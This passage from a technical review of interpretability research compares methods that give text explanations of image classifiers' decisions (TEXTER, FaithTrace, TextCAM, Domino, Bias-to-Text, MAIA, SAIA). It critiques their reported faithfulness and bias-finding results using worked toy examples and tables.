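4. CLIP's text encoder turns a bank of 130 phrases per class into vectors. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of the phrases from the class name alone, and the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL writes 30 after seeing the picture and the class name. The phrases most similar to the concept image's features become the explanation.

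If U is the set of six units, the concept image is the image x′ that maximises

Σ_(j∈U) fⱼ(x′) − λ R(x′)

where R penalises unnatural images. The optimiser keeps the strength of each spatial frequency fixed, which also helps the result resemble a photograph.

Transformer units often mix several properties, so TEXTER can replace them with the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The dictionary has eight times as many entries as the classifier has features, and only 10% of them are active for any one picture.

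On the invented classifier, a version of TEXTER that kept only one unit would select water and drop the branches in the first step. The concept image would show mostly water, and the best phrase might be "lake". In a real example, Text-To-Concept explained the prediction "person" with "sedan shape" and "dashboard" because the picture also showed a car. TEXTER explained the same prediction with "hairstyle" and "facial expression".

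The photograph affects the concept image only by determining which six units are chosen. The optimiser uses the unweighted sum of their activations, so how much each unit contributed to the prediction has no effect. Two pictures with the same six units get essentially the same concept image, even if one prediction depended mostly on water and the other mostly on shape. The optimiser can also activate units outside the six, and CLIP's phrases may then describe those.

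### Whether the concept images preserve the decision

TEXTER's developers checked the concept images by giving them back to the classifier. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* reports how often, for 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the classifier assigned the concept images to the same class as the original photograph.

| Classifier | Without sparse autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
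|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| ViT | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The autoencoder is necessary for the two transformers, but it worsens the results for the convolutional networks. Even for the ViT, the logits of the concept images and the photographs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.44. The highest-scoring class was nearly always the same, but the other classes' scores often differed.

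A concept image that passes the test contains enough for the classifier to give the same answer, but the classifier may be using different features to reach it. In the invented classifier, an image with features (10, 0, 0) has a "waterbird" logit of 10. This image could pass the test without containing any water, although water contributed most to the original prediction.

### Scores that favour the method they come from

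The developers also compared the chosen phrases with images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. These results are for a ResNet-50. PASCAL VOC is a collection of photographs that often show several objects.

| Method | Concept images, PASCAL VOC | Concept images, ImageNet | Original photographs, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases from the bank | 0.205 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.207 | 0.231 | 0.317 |
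| TEXTER | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

Each method leads on the images it used to select its phrases. TEXTER leads in the first two columns, which use its own synthesised images, and Text-To-Concept leads in the third, which uses the original photographs. Neither result shows which phrases the decision depends on, and the developers acknowledge that such scores don't directly measure causal faithfulness.

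An appendix reports a test that does involve the classifier. For each phrase, a segmentation model marks the matching region of the photograph. The researchers then delete the region step by step, or insert it into a blank image, and track the score of the predicted class. If the phrases name important evidence, deletion should give a low average score and insertion a high one:

| Method | ResNet-50, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | ViT, deletion | ViT, insertion |
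|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | 0.300 | 0.482 | 0.292 | 0.384 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.308 | 0.481 | 0.292 | 0.390 |
| TEXTER | 0.280 | 0.490 | 0.270 | 0.405 |

TEXTER did best on both measures for all five classifiers tested, while Text-To-Concept was hardly better than random phrases. These results are better evidence than the similarity scores, but the differences are small, and the test doesn't distinguish phrases that cover nearly the same pixels, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern".

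The design also makes the comparison easier for TEXTER. When a classifier predicts several classes for a photograph, the bank contains the phrases for all of them. A method can beat random choice just by choosing phrases that belong to the right object, such as "hairstyle" for a person next to a car. Choosing randomly from the predicted class's own 130 phrases would be a fairer baseline.

### Ranking phrases by their effect on the logit

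Yamauchi and colleagues, who also developed TEXTER, later concluded that similarity in CLIP's space was the wrong way to choose phrases. Their newer method, FaithTrace, keeps the linear map A and the bank of phrases but needs no concept images. For a phrase with CLIP vector t, it finds the direction in the classifier's feature space that raises the similarity fastest:

v = gradient of cos(A(f(x)), t) with respect to f(x)

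It then ranks the phrases by how fast the logit rises in that direction. For a linear head, this rate is w(c) · v / |v|. The researchers also checked whether the directions matched their phrases by moving features along the directions and synthesising images for the moved features. The images for "vibrant blue plumage" showed blue, feather-like patterns.

They counted how often the top phrase had a direction that lowered the logit of the predicted class:

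| Method | ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | 86% | 79% |
| Text-To-Concept | 39% | 49% |
| TEXTER | 25% | 63% |
| FaithTrace | 4% | 4% |

FaithTrace's low figures are unsurprising because it selects phrases by the same quantity. TEXTER selects important units first, but its 63% is still worse than Text-To-Concept's result on the same classifier, so that step doesn't guarantee that the final phrase describes something that supports the prediction.

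A negative score doesn't always mean that a property counts against the class, however. Cosine similarity to "water" rises when the features contain more water, but also when they contain less of everything else. Suppose that the map leaves the invented features unchanged and that each phrase matches exactly one of them. For the duck on the pond, the directions and scores are:

| Phrase | Direction before scaling to length 1 | Score | Change in the logit if the feature is set to 0 |
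|---|---|---|---|
| Bird shape | (2, −1, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| Water | (−1, 2, −1) | 1.22 | −2 |
| Branches | (−1, −1, 2) | −1.22 | 0 |

The ranking is correct, but the bird's shape scores 0 even though it supports the prediction, and branches score below 0 even though they have no effect. This may partly explain why 86% of the random phrases had negative scores for the ResNet-50, although language models wrote all of them to describe the predicted class. The order of FaithTrace's scores is therefore more informative than their signs.

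In one case, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Text-To-Concept's top phrase was "bird in motion", while FaithTrace's was "wetland habitat". Most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands, so the background is a plausible cause of the error. Putting the same jay on a different background would test this.

### TextCAM: words for a heat map

*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds words to class activation maps, the family of heat maps that includes Grad-CAM. These methods give each feature map j a weight wⱼ and add up the weighted maps. TextCAM uses the same weights to add up the meanings of the feature maps instead.

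To find the meaning of feature map j, the method collects the training pictures that activate it most and those that activate it least. It encodes both groups with CLIP and finds the direction pⱼ that best separates them. For a new picture in which the map's average activation is aⱼ, the explanation starts from the vector

T = Σⱼ wⱼ × aⱼ × pⱼ

The method then looks for a few phrases whose CLIP vectors together come close to T, with a penalty for choosing phrases that mean nearly the same thing. On the invented classifier, T is 1 × p(shape) + 2 × p(water) + 0 × p(branches), so the branches have no influence on the text. These coefficients equal the contributions that integrated gradients give for a linear head with a zero baseline. CLIP still determines the names, so p(water) may point partly towards boats.

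Zhao and colleagues tested TextCAM on computer-drawn images of red or blue cubes and balls. They trained two heads on the same frozen encoder, one to recognise shape and the other colour. For a red ball, both heads receive the same features and have nearly the same heat map, so a caption of the features would be the same for both. TextCAM ranked "ball" first for the shape head and "red" first for the colour head. For each head, it chose the right word out of six for all 100 test pictures, even when there were yellow cylinders nearby.

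This is a good way to separate what the decision uses from what the features contain, because only the decision differs between the two heads. But the right word was always the name of the class, so a program that repeated the classifier's answer would also score 100% whenever the classifier was right. A harder version would train two heads to give the same answers for different reasons, for example, one recognising a toy by its shape and the other by its colour.

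The researchers also trained a shape classifier on pictures in which 90% of cubes were blue, 90% of balls were red and 90% of cylinders were yellow. They used a separate linear classifier to identify the 175 of the 2,048 features that were most useful for recognising colour. Setting these to zero raised the shape classifier's accuracy from 75.7% to 84.3% on a test set with balanced colours, and TextCAM's most frequent words shifted from colours to shapes.

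The shift suggests that the words follow the decision. However, accuracy also rose from 87.7% to 95.3% on pictures with the original colour bias, where colour is a helpful cue and removing it should lower accuracy. The gain may therefore have another cause, such as the removal of noisy features. Setting 175 randomly chosen features to zero would help test whether it does.

### Changing the named property

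The most direct test of a text explanation is to change the property it names and see whether the prediction changes as the text implies. Goyal and colleagues define the effect of a concept C on a classifier's output F as

effect = E[F(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[F(image) | do(C = 0)]

Here "do" means setting the concept and leaving everything else as it was, rather than comparing pictures that happen to have the concept with pictures that don't. If bicycles and cars often appear together, pictures with cars will have higher "bicycle" scores on average, even if the classifier ignores cars. Editing the cars out would leave the scores unchanged, showing that cars have no effect on them.

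Suppose two explanations of the "waterbird" prediction are "a duck on a pond" and "a duck on a pond under branches". Removing one property at a time from the invented classifier's features gives:

| Property removed | Measured change in the logit | Foretold by "a duck on a pond" | Foretold by "a duck on a pond under branches" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird shape | −1 | Decrease | Decrease |
| Water | −2 | Decrease | Decrease |
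| Branches | 0 | No change | Decrease |

The first explanation is right about all three properties and the second about only two. The test must include properties that an explanation leaves out, or "a duck" would also get a perfect score. An explanation that ranks its reasons should also predict which change has the largest effect.

To test whether a classifier uses a named property, one can change either the features or the picture. Changing the features along a direction is exact, but it tests the property only if the direction has the right name. Changing the picture avoids that problem, but an image editor that erases a pond may also alter the duck. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a score may fall only because the network has never seen such an unnatural picture. If both kinds of change give the same result, the evidence is much stronger, because they are unlikely to fail in the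 same way. The classifier must also stay the same. Taghanaki and colleagues retrained theirs after masking regions on Waterbirds, so the gain in accuracy doesn't measure how much the original classifier relied on the words in TExplain's output.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) automated the test for vision-language models that explain their own answers. A language model picks out the visual evidence that an explanation cites, and an image editor changes that evidence. After a program checks that most of the change is in the right place, the vision-language model answers again. In one case, a model cited the strings as its reason for identifying a racket. When the editor replaced them with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

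A model passes a test only if both its new answer and its new explanation fit the edited picture. The answer can correctly stay the same, for example when a car without headlights is still recognisable by its tyres. Across 300 picture-question pairs, six models averaged between 0.44 and 0.60. The exact scores depend on which language model is the judge, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 with one and 0.54 with another. Ding and colleagues warn that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency, not that the explanation describes the model's internal process.

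SAIA, a system introduced by Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), comes close to the full test for classifiers. A language model proposes a description of what a classifier relies on, such as "teachers in classrooms". An image generator makes some pictures that should score high if the description is right and others that should score low. The measure is the share of pictures that the classifier scores as predicted. If the predictions fail, the language model revises the description and tries again.

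The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with built-in dependencies, such as a bird detector whose score drops when there is no beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the scores better than those of a MILAN-style method that used only the highest-scoring pictures. SAIA's descriptions were less accurate for dependencies that contradict common associations, such as an apron detector that scores higher for men, probably because the language model is biased toward those associations. The generated pictures can also introduce errors, since a picture of a classroom usually also contains desks and children.

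Combinations of cues are harder to test. SAIA found both cues for four of the five models that required two cues together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, but for only one of the five that responded to either cue alone. Suppose a classifier computes max(shape, water) and both features are 1. Removing both lowers the logit to 0, but removing either one leaves it at 1, so a test that changes one property at a time would suggest that neither matters.

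## Concept lists and free text in finding a classifier's errors

Someone has to name a property before anyone can test it by changing it. The name can come from a concept list that people or a language model write in advance, or from free text about the classifier's features or errors. The two sources differ most when nobody suspects the flaw.

The advantage of a list is that every entry has a score for every picture. Suppose the invented classifier mistakes 50 of 1,000 landbirds for waterbirds. If the "water" score is high for 45 of these 50 pictures and 30 of the other 950, a user can compare the two shares, 90% and 3%, and check them again after retraining. Comparing scores also revealed the "indoors" shift between ImageNet and ObjectNet. But if the list has no entry for water, a user cannot find the link between water and the landbird errors this way.

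Free text can mention things that nobody listed, but it is harder to count and check. Suppose the captions of three misclassified birds are "a duck on a pond", "a gull by the shore" and "a bird at sunset". The first two refer to water in different words, and the third may leave out water that is in the picture.

### How the choice of concepts changes the explanation

Most list-based methods also need pictures labelled with the concepts, and the choice of pictures can change the result. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two sets of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same classifier, a ResNet-18 that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene. Both sets are parts of Broden.

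The explanations often differed greatly between ADE20k and Pascal. One method fitted a linear model that predicts the classifier's answer from the concept labels. For "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. Network Dissection gave very different names to 60 of 123 neurons, including one that it labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. For 32 concepts, the CAVs from the two sets had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, although they recognised their concepts well. The researchers suspect that the explanations differ because the pictures show different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They recommend using labelled pictures similar to the classifier's training data, but few such datasets exist.

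Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked whether networks detect the concepts well enough to use them in classification. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from a network's features and measured average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept rank above those without it. After they adjusted for how common each concept is, the median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. All five main concepts in one explanation of "bathroom", including toilet and shower, were harder to detect than bathrooms.

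The researchers argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This is too strict, because combining several unreliable signs can give a reliable answer. Suppose bathrooms have five typical objects that other rooms lack, and a network correctly identifies whether each one is present 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of the five would be right 84% of the time. The network could therefore depend on toilets and showers even though it detects each of them less reliably than it detects bathrooms.

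### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested how well 125 people recruited online could use such explanations. Three groups received lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones they saw in a picture. The interface added up the weights of the marked concepts for each of four possible classes, and participants chose the class they thought the classifier had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example pictures per class instead of concepts.

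| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognised | Classifier's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25% in the last column. The lists' lead over the example pictures is too small to be meaningful. Individual scores varied widely, and with about 31 people per group, a difference of five points has a standard error of about seven.

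The researchers recommend a maximum of 32 concepts, but they base this limit mainly on what people preferred. When participants were offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Longer lists made participants slower and worse at recognising concepts, but hardly affected their predictions. A program could score the concepts and show only the few that contribute most, which would save people most of the work. The study used only pictures for which the explanation agreed with the classifier, so it doesn't show whether people notice a wrong explanation. The volunteers who rated PCBM-ReD's concepts weren't asked to find errors either.

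Colin and colleagues' prediction test was harder because participants saw no explanations of the new pictures, which could have given the answer away. Besides the huskies and foxes, they used leaves from two plant families that most people can't tell apart, and three of the six kinds of heat map helped. Across the tasks, some of the maps that did best on a common test of faithfulness, or how accurately a map shows what a decision depends on, were among the least useful for helping people predict the classifier's decisions.

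Their experiment covered only heat maps, so it doesn't show whether words would do better. But they mention an earlier experiment with artificial pictures in which concept-based explanations didn't help people identify the properties that biased a classifier.

### Describing the errors instead of the features

A simpler approach ignores the features. It collects the pictures that the classifier gets wrong and looks for words that describe them. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, automated this in three steps:

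1. CLIP turns each picture into a vector z.
2. A statistical model sorts the pictures into groups with similar vectors, the same true class y and the same predicted class ŷ.
3. For each group, the method subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class from the group's own average. It then chooses the phrase whose CLIP vector has the largest dot product with the result.

The second step maximises

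Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) × P(zᵢ | j) × [P(yᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

A larger γ puts more weight on grouping images by their kind of error and less on grouping them by appearance. The subtraction in the third step removes what the whole class has in common. Suppose CLIP's vectors had entries for bird, water and forest. If the misclassified landbirds average (1, 1, 0) and all landbirds average (1, 0.1, 0.9), the difference is (0, 0.9, −0.9), which matches "water" and not "bird".

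The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known group of errors, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs with a spurious correlation, it ranked the group's correct name or a synonym first in 41.0% of cases and in the top ten in 55.4%. But Domino selects from a prepared collection of phrases, so, like a concept list, it can miss a flaw that none of them describes.

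Bias-to-Text avoids this limit by starting from captions. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, used ClipCap to caption the misclassified pictures of each class, and a separate program to extract up to 20 common keywords. They then scored each keyword a with CLIP:

score(a) = average cos(a, misclassified pictures) − average cos(a, correctly classified pictures)

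A word such as "bird" fits both groups and gets a low score. These are some of the results for a standard classifier on Waterbirds, where the scores appear to be multiplied by 100:

| Class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy for the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Forest | 2.12 | 61.5% |
| Waterbird | Branch | 1.20 | 35.7% |
| Waterbird | Species | −0.05 | 74.2% |
| Landbird | Ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% |
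| Landbird | Bird | −1.64 | 93.8% |

The method also found the keyword "man" for a classifier of blond hair. The classifier's accuracy on blond people was 86.0% overall but 38.2% for this keyword. On ImageNet, the method found "flower" for ants that CLIP had mistaken for bees.

Bias-to-Text uses free text to find candidates, then scores each one as if it came from a concept list. The score isn't a precise measure of how serious a flaw is. For blond hair, "player" scored 0.42, below the cutoff of 1.0 the researchers used elsewhere, although accuracy for it was just 27.8%. They report a correlation of −0.95 between the score and a measure of accuracy on Waterbirds, but both are calculated from CLIP's similarities for the same correct and misclassified pictures, so a strong correlation is almost inevitable.

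The effect on training is better evidence. Kim and colleagues used the keywords to sort the Waterbirds training pictures by background, then trained a classifier to do well on the worst group. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when they used the true background labels. Training guided by TExplain's words reached a higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but from a much better starting point, so the two results don't show which text is more useful.

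They also report that Bias-to-Text sorts pictures into the hidden groups far more accurately than Domino. But they gave it prompts tailored to each dataset and group names based on its keywords, so the comparison mostly measures how well CLIP sorts pictures once someone has named the groups.

Five captioning models all produced "man", "forest" and "beach", so the main keywords don't depend on one captioner. But on chest X-rays, ClipCap wrote nonsense such as "broken nose". A medical version would need a captioner trained on medical images.

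### Whether people draw the right conclusion from errors

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can find a model's flaws by looking at groups of errors. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 pictures chosen by Domino, by a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, or at random from a model's errors. For each group, the students described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected other pictures that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual for that object.

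The students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures were no more likely to be correct (60%) than all descriptions based on the two algorithms (61%).

Algorithms that select errors can mislead users about what causes them. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 pictures of ducks under branches. If a tool shows mainly the ten errors, a user may wrongly blame the branches. Bias-to-Text helps prevent this mistake by comparing the errors with correctly classified pictures.

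Three students saw each group of pictures, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups. Suggested keywords might have made their answers more consistent, but the students saw the pictures without Domino's phrases. Johnson and colleagues' procedure would also work for comparing concept lists with free text. One group of participants would see concept scores, and another would see sentences about the same classifier. The researchers would then check every suspected flaw on new pictures.

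### Agents that run their own experiments

An AI agent can do this checking itself. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which uses the multimodal model GPT-4V to study a unit or an output of a vision model. MAIA writes short programs that retrieve the 15 pictures that produce the strongest response, generate or edit others, and measure the response to them. For example, it can test whether a unit responds to bow ties by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt. It then revises its description and repeats the process.

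The researchers built 85 artificial units with known behaviour and asked people which descriptions matched that behaviour better. People preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time and to human experts' 53% of the time.

MAIA also helped improve a classifier of four dog breeds, each of which usually appeared against its own type of background. Of the 50 final-layer units it examined, MAIA picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. The researchers trained a new head on these units, using the same biased data, and tested it on pictures with different backgrounds:

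| Units used by the head | Balanced data needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 (original classifier) | No | 73.1% |
| 22 chosen by a standard statistical method | No | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | No | 83.7% |
| 22 chosen by the statistical method | Yes | 86.5% |

The improvement therefore came mainly from which units MAIA chose, not from using fewer of them. This is a good result for a method without balanced data, but it comes from a single classifier.

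When Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to look for biases in an ImageNet classifier, they gave it only the class probabilities, and it found only broad types of failure. They warn that MAIA tends to favour its initial guess and draw conclusions from too few pictures, and that finding no bias doesn't prove there is none. Newer multimodal models are much more capable than GPT-4V and would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

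SAIA, MAIA's successor, addresses the first problem by testing its own conclusions, usually for two to four rounds. Li and colleagues report that SAIA found a previously unknown dependency in the object detector YOLOv8, which relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

An agent's text can also become part of a concept list. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a version of MAIA runs experiments on concepts from a sparse autoencoder or a concept bottleneck model, one at a time. After at most 25 rounds on each concept, it must write a description and a short label. Users can then count and compare the labelled concepts, although each label is only as reliable as the experiments behind it.

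### What access to the features adds

A classifier's own features can be worse than CLIP's for grouping its errors. When Eyuboglu and colleagues used the classifier's features instead of CLIP's in Domino's first step, the share of correct pictures among the top ten in a group fell by nearly 15 percentage points on photographs. A classifier may fail on a rare kind of picture because its features don't distinguish that kind from others, in which case they can't group those pictures either. The gap was much smaller for spurious correlations, probably because a classifier that relies on a cue has to represent it.

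The features are more useful for explaining why the errors occur. Bias-to-Text's keywords usually name the opposite of the cue, such as "forest" when the classifier relies on water. Suppose the invented classifier misclassifies ducks that sit under branches on dry land, and branches have no weight for either class. Captions of the errors would mention branches, so a user might think the branches caused the errors. The features and weights show that the branches contribute nothing and that the 2 points from water are missing. An agent like SAIA could reach the same conclusion without the features by generating images of ducks under branches on land and on water, but it would first have to include water among its hypotheses.

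Features can also reveal a flaw before it causes any errors. If every waterbird in the test set is on water, relying on water causes no mistakes with waterbirds, so there are no such errors to caption. TextCAVs found a similar flaw in a chest X-ray network. Its sentences showed that the network relied on support devices, which testing had missed because the test data had the same bias.
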